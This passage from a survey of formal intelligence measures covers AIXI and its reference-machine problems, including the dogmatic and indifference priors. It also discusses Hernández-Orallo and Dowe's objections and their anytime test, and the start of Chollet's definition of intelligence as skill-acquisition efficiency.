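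AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one always gives 0.5 points. AIXI assigns a probability of 1/4 to an environment in which the right lever always gives 1 point and 3/4 to one in which it always gives nothing. If only one pull remains, the right lever gives 0.25 points on average, so AIXI pulls the left one. With ten pulls remaining, pulling left every time earns 5 points. Trying the right lever first earns 10 points if it gives points. If it doesn't, AIXI switches to the left lever and earns 4.5. The average is 5.875, so AIXI tries the right lever first.

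No computer can run AIXI, because ξ is incomputable. Hutter therefore constructed AIXItl, which limits the programs it considers to a length of l bits and a running time of t. He showed that AIXItl is superior, in a sense he defines, to any other agent within the same limits, but it needs computation time of the order t × 2^l. When l is 100, 2^l is already about 10³⁰.

Compression enters the theory through description length, which sets both the weight of each environment in the score and the starting weight of each hypothesis in AIXI's predictions. But Υ adds up reward, so an agent that predicted everything perfectly and chose bad actions would score badly. An agent can also score well without compressing anything. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a finite look-up table of AIXI's actions can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, as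 long as it covers enough cycles that the rewards after them hardly matter.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter and Legg, stress that AIXI is a learning algorithm. Its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training algorithm, judged by average performance over a lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with a finished model, one must first give AIXI the same training data. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only as the set grows toward all computable tasks.

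### Random programs as test environments

A tester can't add up infinitely many environments or compute their complexities. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, get around both problems by sampling. They draw the bits of each program at random, which makes short programs more common in the right proportion, so a plain average over N sampled programs can stand in for the weighted sum:

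$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^\pi_{p_i}$$

Each term is the total reward that the agent collected in one trial with program p_i as its environment. This method avoids considerable computation, because finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had required over two trillion program runs.

Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. In some languages of this kind, every sequence of symbols is a valid program, which makes random sampling easy. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols and put the agent's recent actions on the program's input tape. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which left about 90% of the programs. One bit in each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acted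 at random would average zero. Legg and Veness took this baseline from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, whose anytime test also samples environments.

They tested six agents, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in this order:

| Place | Agent | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI with a limited world model and randomly simulated futures |
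| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0) but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Learns how much each action is worth after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its advantage, apparently because its more complex world model takes longer to learn. The ranking of the other agents did not change. Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's power directly. More planning consistently raised its score. A larger world model seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size, but the error margins were too wide to be sure.

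The results show that the formula can produce a usable test. They are weaker evidence that it measures intelligence, because the researchers checked the scores only against their own expectations of which agents were better. There is also little evidence about how the choice of reference machine affects the results. Changing the number of symbols on the tape or the order of observation and reward made no qualitative difference, but these were small modifications of one machine, BF. Legg and Veness call BF a single data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that it was the first machine they tried. They expected a different kind of machine to favour different agents. If the machine resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, list-based environments would be common, so developers could raise an agent's score by making it better at handling lists.

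### What a bad reference machine can do

Swapping two complexities in the three-environment example reverses the result. Suppose a second reference machine gives environment C a complexity of 2 and environment A a complexity of 10. The generalist still scores 0.141, but the specialist now scores 0.25. The invariance theorem allows this, since no complexity has changed by more than 8 bits. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

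If an agent as capable as AIXI only had to predict, a poor choice of reference machine would cause only a limited number of errors, though the limit could be high. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that learn from samples of one machine's mixture and are then given samples from another's. The same form of guarantee holds after the switch, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the translator between the machines. If complexities differ by at most 8 bits between the machines, for example, the relative weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 65,536.

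Agents have no such guarantee, because they see only the consequences of the actions they take. In the two-lever example, suppose AIXI still assigns probability 1/4 to the environment where the right lever gives 1 point every time, but in the other environment pulling the right lever now ends all reward forever. With n pulls remaining, the left lever gives n/2 points, while the right lever gives n/4 on average. AIXI will therefore never pull the right lever, however many pulls remain, so it won't find out if that lever is in fact harmless and gives twice as many points as the left one.

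Leike and Hutter turned this into a general theorem. Take any computable policy π, which can be as silly as one likes, and build an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ν sends the agent to what Leike and Hutter call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. Then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

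Leike and Hutter prove that this is a legitimate universal mixture, and they call its starting weights the dogmatic prior. ν and ξ give identical predictions while the agent follows π, so nothing it observes can make ν less credible. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Even if a deviation would earn the maximum reward under ξ, its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

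A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict sequences badly. Suppose the agent gets a reward for each correctly predicted bit, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. If it maximizes only the next reward, it predicts well again, because possible losses of later reward no longer affect its choices. The failure therefore comes from combining the prior with planning.

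A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles. Its reference machine requires each program to begin with m extra bits, and it flips the agent's action in every cycle where the corresponding bit is 1. All combinations of extra bits have equal weight, so the mixture gives equal weight to the flipped and unflipped versions of each action. Every policy is therefore optimal for AIXI. Leike and Hutter describe this machine as unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. The construction also stops working if the agent's lifetime is lengthened while the machine stays the same.

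Several results about Υ follow from the dogmatic prior. If Υ and AIXI use different reference machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum that any agent could get. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if Υ's reference machine is chosen to suit it. One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a measure that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other first action forever.

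Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than an agent in one environment, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then rewards the first agent forever and gives the rival nothing, so the rival does worse there. Leike and Hutter conclude that their results undermine all existing claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had presented AIXI fifteen years earlier as having no parameters, but they call it "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

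### Looking for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter had already proposed a remedy in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, for instance by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and found that it had little effect on the order of their simple example agents either. But they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the simplest machine. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but this attempt failed mathematically.

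Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between a machine and some trusted standard, which might exclude rigged machines. They object that this only moves the choice to the standard. Their figures also suggest that the requirement would have to be strict to exclude a machine that favours a simple policy like "do nothing". With ε = 0.01, a 7-bit translator is enough to run the trusted machine on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction needs roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the trusted machine, the policy π and ε, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

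Legg and Veness had suggested that agents as powerful as AIXI would do well on any reference machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample if the agent chooses its own actions during training. An agent with this prior would also follow π during training, and as long as π kept yielding reward, it would learn nothing that could lead it to abandon π.

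A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. In the lever example, such an agent would eventually try the right lever, and if that lever really did end all reward, the agent would get none from then on. Leike and Hutter raise the same concern about BayesExp, an exploring agent by Tor Lattimore whose average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero on any reference machine. BayesExp has to take actions that it knows will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, because even the best possible value is low there. Exploration therefore repairs a theorem about AIXI without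 clearly making it a better agent, and it leaves the weights in Υ unchanged.

Later researchers have mostly narrowed the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on one machine as a convention and write translators for whatever languages they prefer. This would keep the hidden constants small in results about prediction. It would also make Υ scores comparable between laboratories, but researchers could still disagree about whether the agreed machine ranks agents correctly.

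Genewein and colleagues are less troubled than Leike and Hutter were. They write that AIXI's starting probabilities are "not an arbitrary choice" and follow from first principles in algorithmic information theory. That may justify halving the weight for each bit, but it doesn't settle which machine to count the bits on. However, they don't mean their use of the measure literally, and they suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so a gentler option would be to give the other tasks less weight. Either way, human interests would partly determine how tasks are weighted, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to leave to mathematics.

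### Are simple environments more likely?

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, they would still have to justify giving simple environments more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but they reject using Occam's razor to set the weights. They argue that people differ enormously in what they call simple, and they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In nature, simple things such as elementary particles exist alongside complex things such as the galaxies they form.

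Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can be useful for other reasons. One argument from statistical learning theory is that learners who prefer simple hypotheses generalise better from their data, and the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has shown that it works without assuming that the truth is simple. This argument supports Occam's razor as a method for learners, but it doesn't establish how much weight a tester should give each environment.

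Legg and Hutter need weights that shrink toward zero as environments become more complex. Infinitely many weights can add up to a finite total only if they shrink toward zero, and only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit. But many other sets of weights also meet this requirement, including some that count chess for more than a coin-guessing game. Legg and Hutter also argue that a test should reward the use of Occam's razor, but this assumes that using it is intelligent in the environments that matter.

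The objection is weaker against Solomonoff induction, where the starting weights are only a first guess that is corrected as data arrive. In Υ the same weights are part of the definition of success, and nothing an agent or tester observes changes them.

Dominitz and Manski prefer a decision theory that first discards any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Nearly everyone accepts this step, but they disagree about how to choose among the remaining options. Leike and Hutter's theorem on Pareto optimality implies that this step discards no agents when they are compared across all computable environments, so any ranking of agents has to come from the weights on those environments.

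## 2010 to 2017: Hernández-Orallo's objections to compression-based tests

José Hernández-Orallo helped invent the C-test, and he agreed with most of Legg and Hutter's defence of a formal definition of intelligence. His objections to compression-based tests, many of them made with David Dowe, are about what the tests measure and whether anyone could run them. Some apply to tests like his own, in which the examinee only continues a sequence, and others apply to Legg and Hutter's Υ.

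### A small program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines that uses keywords to identify the type of question. If it finds "insert" or "what" near "number" or "series", followed by digits, it treats the question as a number sequence. It then checks for the patterns that IQ tests use most, such as a fixed difference, a fixed ratio or a Fibonacci series, and calculates the next number. For word puzzles, it searches a word list. When asked for two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", for example, it tries every ending and finds "de".

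The program had no method for number matrices, odd-one-out questions, codes, or questions about compass directions. For picture questions with n options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a point, the average score from guessing. They also retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read.

| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
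| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The program averaged 105.5 on Eysenck's eight tests but only 77.75 on the other four, so the Eysenck tests raised its overall average considerably. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on mathematics and patterns and badly on general knowledge and language. It had so much human help that "passing" overstates the result. It also could do none of the thousands of other things that a person who scores 107.5 on an Eysenck test can do.

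In 2011 Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have a unique set of IQ tests drawn up for a computer, and doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that Sanghi and Dowe had already done so in 2003. This answers only part of the challenge, because Detterman wanted new tests, and Sanghi and Dowe admit that their program would fail a test whose questions it couldn't recognise.

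The best defence of IQ tests for machines is probably that designers can write new questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that designers would have to keep replacing the questions as programs improved. This has already happened with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep automated visitors out. They also object that IQ tests don't start from a formal definition of intelligence.

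### What sequence tests leave out

The C-test does start from a definition, but specialised programs are a problem for it too. Hernández-Orallo had suspected from the beginning that such tests were incomplete, and outlined a way to divide them into factors and look for the other abilities a complete test would need.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also accept Legg and Hutter's complaint that the examinee has nothing to plan. They add that an interactive test demands more perception, memory and selective attention. Someone exploring a building, for instance, has to remember what was behind the last door.

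The remaining objection is about which kind of compression to use. Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011), in *Compression and intelligence*, warn against "a naive view of 'intelligence as compression'". They prefer a two-part code to Solomonoff's mixture of all theories. In a two-part code, an agent commits to one theory and lists whatever the theory doesn't explain. They consider this more natural for agents with limited resources and more suitable for agents that cooperate. For example, if two robots are searching a building together, one can easily tell the other that the doors on the north side are locked except the third, but it would have much more trouble passing on a weighted average of ten thousand theories about the doors.

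The best reply is that mixtures predict better than a single theory, as Poland and Hutter's example showed. An agent that works alone and has plenty of computing power would therefore predict less well if it committed to one theory. The two-part code looks like the better choice for agents that have little computing power or work with partners.

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado proposed that intelligence is "the ability of explanatory compression", as Sanghi and Dowe quote them. By 2010 Hernández-Orallo clearly no longer thought that a test of compression was sufficient. It is less clear whether he thinks compression is necessary. In 2011 he and his colleagues still argued that it has a place in intelligence tests, through communication and what they call mind-reading, which roughly means that agents have to model one another. But the test that he and Dowe proposed in 2010 scores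 only an agent's rewards, not how well it compresses anything, and uses program length to decide which problems to set.

### The weight on simple environments

Υ deals with the lack of planning, because its agents act. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object to its weights. If a tester sampled environments by those weights, one with a complexity of 1 would come up half the time. They estimate that about 16 environments, all with a complexity of 4 or less, would have about 95% of the total weight, leaving 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen".

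Suppose one agent solves every problem below 20 bits and none above, while another does reasonably well at every level. Υ gives the first agent a higher score, because problems above 20 bits add very little to it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that the first agent is more intelligent. A genius who was clumsy with simple things would also score poorly.

As a remedy, Hibbard proposed leaving out every environment below some complexity L, which would also make the choice of reference machine matter less. However, nobody knows how to choose L, and a test without easy problems can't measure agents of low intelligence. Complex environments also take longer to explore, which slows testing. A less drastic remedy is to let the weights shrink more slowly as complexity grows, and Chris Wallace had described a way to do this while keeping their total at 1. This would change only the weights in Υ.

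Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves partly defend the original weights. An environment might behave like μ₁ if the agent's first action is a₁ and like μ₂ otherwise. Its complexity is roughly the sum of the complexities of μ₁ and μ₂, but the agent meets only one of them. Complex environments contain many simple parts like this, so an agent that handles simple patterns well will also collect some reward in many complex environments. This makes the weights less distorting than they appear, though an agent that can also handle the complex parts still gets very little credit for it.

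### Environments that can't separate agents

An environment that always gives the same observation and reward has a very short description, so a tester who sampled environments by complexity would draw it often, even though every agent gets the same score in it.

This is a weak objection to the definition, because an environment like that adds the same amount to every agent's Υ and leaves their order unchanged. But a test can include only a limited number of environments, and each one of this kind wastes a place. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be reward-sensitive, which means that at any point, at least two sequences of actions, no longer than some limit n, must lead to different total rewards.

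The rule still allows permanent mistakes. A door may lock behind the agent forever, as long as the agent's actions on the other side still affect its reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered requiring that every mistake be reversible but rejected the idea, because real mistakes often can't be undone and because agents would have less reason to think ahead. Some ordinary games break even the weaker rule. In draughts, a player can reach a position where every move loses against a good opponent. The tester can fix this by including the length of the game in the score, so that losing in 45 moves scores higher than losing in 25.

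The rule would also exclude the hell that Leike and Hutter later used, where a single deviation brings a reward of 0 forever. It wouldn't exclude a slightly milder hell in which the reward varied between 0 and 0.001. Excluding that one too would require a minimum difference between the two rewards, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention only as an option.

They also object to how Υ counts rewards. Since these are never negative, an agent that presses buttons at random still builds up a score. They propose letting rewards range from −1 to 1 and using only balanced environments, where random behaviour averages zero. In one example, a robot faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball, and one is empty. Pressing the button under the white ball earns 1 point, and pressing the one under the black ball loses 1. Four arrangements are equally likely.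 The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2. One that always presses the second button, or always the third, averages −1/4, and one that presses at random averages 0.

Υ also caps the total reward in each environment at 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment where the reward for a correct press is 1/2 in the first round that offers one, then 1/4, then 1/8. After those three rounds, only 1/8 of the possible reward is left. They say such environments make agents hasty. An agent that spends the three rounds working out the rule and then never makes a mistake can earn at most 1/8, while a lucky guesser might earn far more. So the cap doesn't reliably favour agents that learn from few observations, which Legg and Hutter could say was their aim. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe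 use the average reward per action instead, so an early mistake counts no more than a late one.

### Slow agents

Υ ignores how long an agent thinks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They also point out that ignoring time makes intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, because an exhaustive search, of which AIXI is the extreme case, would be enough.

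Legg and Hutter had deliberately left time out because they considered efficiency important but not part of what intelligence means. Psychologists similarly distinguish speed tests from tests of potential, and put intelligence tests in the second group. They reason that many hard problems would defeat a dull person even with unlimited time.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this is probably true, but that speed and intelligence are still not independent. A system that finds a reasonable action quickly and improves it if given longer seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing useful for an hour. They offer both timed and untimed versions of their test. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent.

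### How the anytime test works

Their replacement for Υ is the anytime test. The tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Because it is meant for people, animals and machines of any speed, it has to work without prior knowledge of how clever or fast the examinee is. It measures both by adjusting two numbers, the complexity level ξ and the time slot τ.

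The complexity of an environment combines its length with its slowest response:

$$Kt^{\max}(\mu, n) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=\mu}\left[\ell(p) + \log_2 t_{\max}(p, n)\right]$$

Here t_max is the largest number of steps that program p takes to respond to any action within the first n cycles. Without a limit on n, a tester might never finish calculating t_max. The time term also excludes environments that would leave the examinee waiting for hours.

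The test starts with ξ = 1 and τ = 1 microsecond, then repeats the same round. The tester picks a balanced, reward-sensitive environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ that the agent hasn't seen before. If there are none left, ξ goes up by 1. The agent plays until the slot ends, and the tester records its average reward R. Then both numbers change:

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi\left(1 + \tfrac{R}{2}\right), \qquad \tau \leftarrow 1.5\,\tau$$

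A perfect round raises the level by half, and the worst possible round cuts it in half. The final score is the average of R over all rounds.

The size of R matters because an agent might otherwise cheat. If the level went up one step after a success and down one after a failure, an agent could score 1 on an easy problem, score −0.01 on the next to drop back down, and average nearly 0.5 without facing a hard problem. Under the actual rule, a perfect round at level 4 takes the agent to level 6. It then needs a reward of −2/3 to return to level 4, so its average over the two rounds is only 1/6.

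Another trick is to act quickly at random until luck produces a good average, and then stop. To prevent this, the test counts only a share of the agent's actions, equal to the share of the time slot that had passed when the agent last acted. If the agent makes ten moves in the first half of a slot and then rests, only the first five count.

The first time slot lasts one microsecond, which puts slow agents at a large disadvantage. A person who needs a second to respond scores 0 in the first 35 rounds because the slots are too short. A test of 47 rounds takes a little over six minutes, and the person could average at most 12/47, or about 0.26, even by playing perfectly from round 36 onward. After 60 rounds, which take about 20 hours, the maximum average is still only 0.42. A machine that responds within a microsecond could average 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters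 less the longer the test runs, but by this calculation the disadvantage shrinks very slowly. A tester can avoid it by starting with longer slots if the examinee's speed is roughly known, or by using the untimed version, which counts interactions instead of seconds.

The value the score would settle at is also uncertain. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected a person in an endless test to keep averaging above zero even as complexity grew without limit, because complex environments contain simple patterns the person could exploit. They had not confirmed this for their measure of complexity. If such patterns became too rare, everyone's score would eventually drift toward zero.

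### People against Q-learning

Before trying the test on people, the researchers needed a supply of environments. In one simple version, the agent moves around a grid of 9 × 9 cells whose opposite edges are joined. Two objects called Good and Evil move around the same grid, each repeating a fixed path. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{d(\text{agent}, \text{Good}) + 1} - \frac{1}{d(\text{agent}, \text{Evil}) + 1}$$

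where d is the distance. An agent in the same cell as Good, with Evil three cells away, gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If it swaps Good for Evil, it gets −0.75. Random movement averages zero because the two objects have mirror-image rewards. If Good always moves left, an agent can wander until it gets more than 0.5, which only happens in Good's cell, and then move left too. The full class of environments replaces the grid with randomly generated networks of cells and allows much more complicated behaviour.

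Insa Cabrera (2011) tried out a prototype with these environments in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised. She wanted to check that a standard learning algorithm got sensible results, and to see whether the difference between its scores and people's matched the real difference in intelligence. The algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates how much each action is worth in each situation and updates the estimate after every reward. People and the program did identical exercises through different interfaces. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that a fair interface must neither add nor hide information about the task.

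People did not clearly beat the Q-learning algorithm. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as evidence against the prototype test, since nobody believed that Q-learning was about as intelligent as a person. They concluded that the prototype might well be universal, meaning that any kind of agent could take it, but that it "does not measure intelligence properly".

They list several possible reasons. The prototype did not adapt to the examinee as the 2010 design required. Its patterns had low complexity and contained no noise, the class of environments was quite limited, and there were no other agents whose behaviour the examinee had to understand. The trial doesn't show which of these mattered most. The low complexity fits the objection to Υ's weights particularly well, because in a simple environment simple statistics about past rewards are often enough, and a person's other abilities are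 of little use.

But if researchers reject a test whenever people fail to win, the test can never show that people are worse than a machine at something that matters. Legg and Veness had relied on their expectations in the same way. A formal definition was supposed to make such expectations unnecessary, but Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues still used them to decide whether the test worked.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had worried from the start about the missing social behaviour. They cite an experiment in which young children and chimpanzees had very similar skills for dealing with physical objects, but the children were better at dealing with others. A randomly generated program will almost never contain another intelligent being, whereas animals have evolved among competitors, partners and prey. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest first testing many agents alone and then putting agents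 of similar intelligence into the environments together. This would bring the test closer to the conditions that shaped human intelligence, though an agent's score would then depend on which other agents it was tested with.

### From the problem to its solution

The anytime test still selects environments by the complexity of their descriptions. This was reasonable for the C-test, because the program that generates the series a, d, g, j is also the explanation that the examinee has to find. But in an interactive environment, the description of the world and a good way of acting in it are two different programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give several examples of how much the two can differ.

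| Environment | Description | Doing well in it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves without any pattern for 1,000 cycles, then repeats itself forever | Long | Easy for an agent with a large memory |
| Always responds in the same way, except in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when a complicated formula applies | Long | Easy in nearly every cycle |
| Becomes complicated only after one particular sequence of n actions | Long | Easy unless the agent happens on that sequence |
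| The game of Go | Short | Hard |

In the second environment, the complicated formula applies in only 10 of the first 1,000 cycles. In the third, with two possible actions and n = 20, an agent that acts at random has less than one chance in a million of finding the complicated part.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that an environment with a short description must look simple, but they also point out that Go has very simple rules and becomes more elaborate the more one plays. They separate learning the rules, which is easier for Go than for chess, from playing well. Including an opponent need not make the description much longer, since a short program can play by exhaustive search. Υ ignores running time and would give this environment a large weight for its size, while Kt^max counts running time but would add only its logarithm.

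Hernández-Orallo later moved from the complexity of the problem to the effort of finding its solution. One can express this by applying Levin's formula to the agent's policy instead of the environment:

$$D(\mu) = \min_{\pi\ \text{acceptable in}\ \mu}\left[\ell(\pi) + \log_2 \text{time}(\pi, \mu)\right]$$

Like the C-test's Kt, this is the logarithm of the work a blind search would need, in this case to find and run an acceptable policy. By this measure, the first three environments in the table are easy, because short policies do well in them, and Go is hard. If D defines the levels, the tester can score interactive tasks with Hernández-Orallo's 2015 formula for the C-test and choose openly how much weight to give the harder levels. Simple environments then no longer dominate the total merely because their descriptions are short.

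This measure has its own weaknesses. Someone must decide what counts as an acceptable policy, and that choice can change the difficulty enormously. In draughts, a policy that makes legal moves can be very short, while one that never loses is much longer or much slower. The lengths still depend on the reference machine. People and learning programs also don't search blindly, so a problem with a high D might be easy for an examinee who has seen something like it. The C-test results are somewhat reassuring on this last point, since the computed difficulties did predict where people went wrong.

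D measures the effort an agent needs to find a solution on its own, starting from nothing. Sanghi and Dowe's program needed almost no such effort to continue a number sequence, because they had already studied IQ tests and written the common patterns into the code. To separate their work from the program's, a tester would also have to know what the program contained before the test. Chollet, who drew on Hernández-Orallo's work, made that prior knowledge part of his definition of intelligence.

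## 2019: Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras neural-network library, built partly on Hernández-Orallo's surveys of AI testing, which distinguish tests of skill at one task, such as chess, from tests of abilities that carry over to many tasks. Hernández-Orallo also argued that AI research should aim at machines that can do tasks nobody prepared them for. Chollet thought researchers had mostly measured skill at single tasks and mistaken it for intelligence.

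### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task without making it more intelligent. They can build in prior knowledge, as Sanghi and Dowe did with their IQ-test program, or supply unlimited training data. He illustrates the use of data with a hashtable, a simple structure that stores entries and looks them up. Suppose a hashtable for a driving game stores a good response to each of a billion situations, and in a new situation uses the response from the most similar one. With enough entries it could drive very well, but it would have learned nothing that helps with a second game, for which it would need another billion entries.

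OpenAI Five, an AI system that played the team video game Dota 2, needed 45,000 years of game time, according to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a blog post about Chollet's paper. Professional players have spent less than ten years on the game. OpenAI Five beat people at first, but they could beat it after a few days of practice.

ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs Chollet's benchmark, makes the same argument and defines artificial general intelligence as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans". Skill still matters. A passenger in a self-driving car wants it to drive well and has little reason to care how many miles of training it needed. But a tester can't tell from the car's skill alone how it would cope with something new.

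### A scope of human tasks

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. He includes a scope because he thinks no system can be intelligent at everything. He supports this with David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, under which all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

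A three-bit example shows why. A predictor is given the first two bits of a string and predicts the third. After 00, the string could be 000 or 001, so either prediction is right for one string and wrong for the other. The same is true after 01, 10 and 11. Every predictor therefore gets exactly four of the eight strings right, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or that they will break.

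The theorem depends on weighting all problems equally. Chollet had used it in an earlier essay to argue against runaway machine intelligence. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum reply to that essay, objects that problems are not equally weighted in our universe, and that a machine could outperform people here even if it would be helpless in a universe of pure randomness. Legg and Hutter's Υ also avoids the theorem, because it gives simple environments more weight. So the theorem shows that a measure of intelligence has to favour some problems over others, but not that it should favour human problems over simple ones.

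Chollet's case for a human scope has to rest instead on the fact that people are the only example of general intelligence we can compare machines with, and that their abilities are themselves specialised. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* gives some examples of this specialisation. People are good at finding the shortest path that meets some conditions but terrible at finding the longest, although the two problems are much the same for a computer. They have an instinct for geometry in two and three dimensions but not in four. Physical fitness is also general only within a limited scope. LeBron James would probably learn to juggle faster than most of us, so fitness is a real and fairly general quality. But if we defined it as performance at an average place in the solar system, everyone's fitness would be zero.

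Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that using human intelligence as the standard is anthropocentric, but grants that it makes the definition somewhat more precise. I think the objection is weaker against the formula than against Chollet's choice of tasks, because a tester can put any set of tasks into the formula. Chollet gives up a single scale, because he leaves the weighting of tasks to people, who may disagree. Legg and Hutter wanted mathematics to determine the weights.

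### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet's formalism distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program it produces. A task presents situations, such as board positions in chess, and scores the responses. The intelligent system uses its internal state to generate a skill program, which turns situations into responses. When an algorithm trains a neural network to play a game, the algorithm is the intelligent system, and the trained network is the skill program.

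In each round of training, the system writes a skill program, the task presents a situation, and the program responds. The task then returns feedback, which the system uses to update its state before the next round. Chollet calls the sequence of rounds a curriculum. After the last round, the system writes a final skill program. This program is evaluated on its own in new situations, and the program's score is its skill.

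Under Chollet's definition, a language model whose parameters no longer change would be a skill program, and any intelligence would belong to the process that produced it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) rejects this and counts a frozen, deterministic model as intelligent within a domain if it consistently gives correct answers there, even though it can't learn. It treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension describing how a system changes over time. The disagreement is partly about which of these two useful quantities should be called intelligence.

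### Generalization difficulty, priors and experience

The formula needs a standard for success, so the tester chooses a skill threshold θ for each task. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches θ in the evaluation, and S_train the shortest one that performs optimally in the training situations. H is Kolmogorov complexity, and H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has x as input. Generalization difficulty is

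$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{train},\, IS_0)}{H(S)}$$

where IS₀ is the intelligent system at the start of training, including its learning algorithm. Chollet also gives a simpler version without IS₀, which ignores what the developers built in.

Chollet describes generalization difficulty (GD) as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained. He must have meant the formula, because he also writes that GD is zero when the shortest training solution is good enough for the evaluation.

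Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers, and every training list is already in order except for its last number. The shortest program that handles these lists moves the last number into place. It fails on the shuffled evaluation lists, but a program that repeats the move for every number succeeds. If the successful program is 100 bits long and the training solution accounts for 60 of those bits, GD is 0.4, provided the system's initial state explains none of the other 40.

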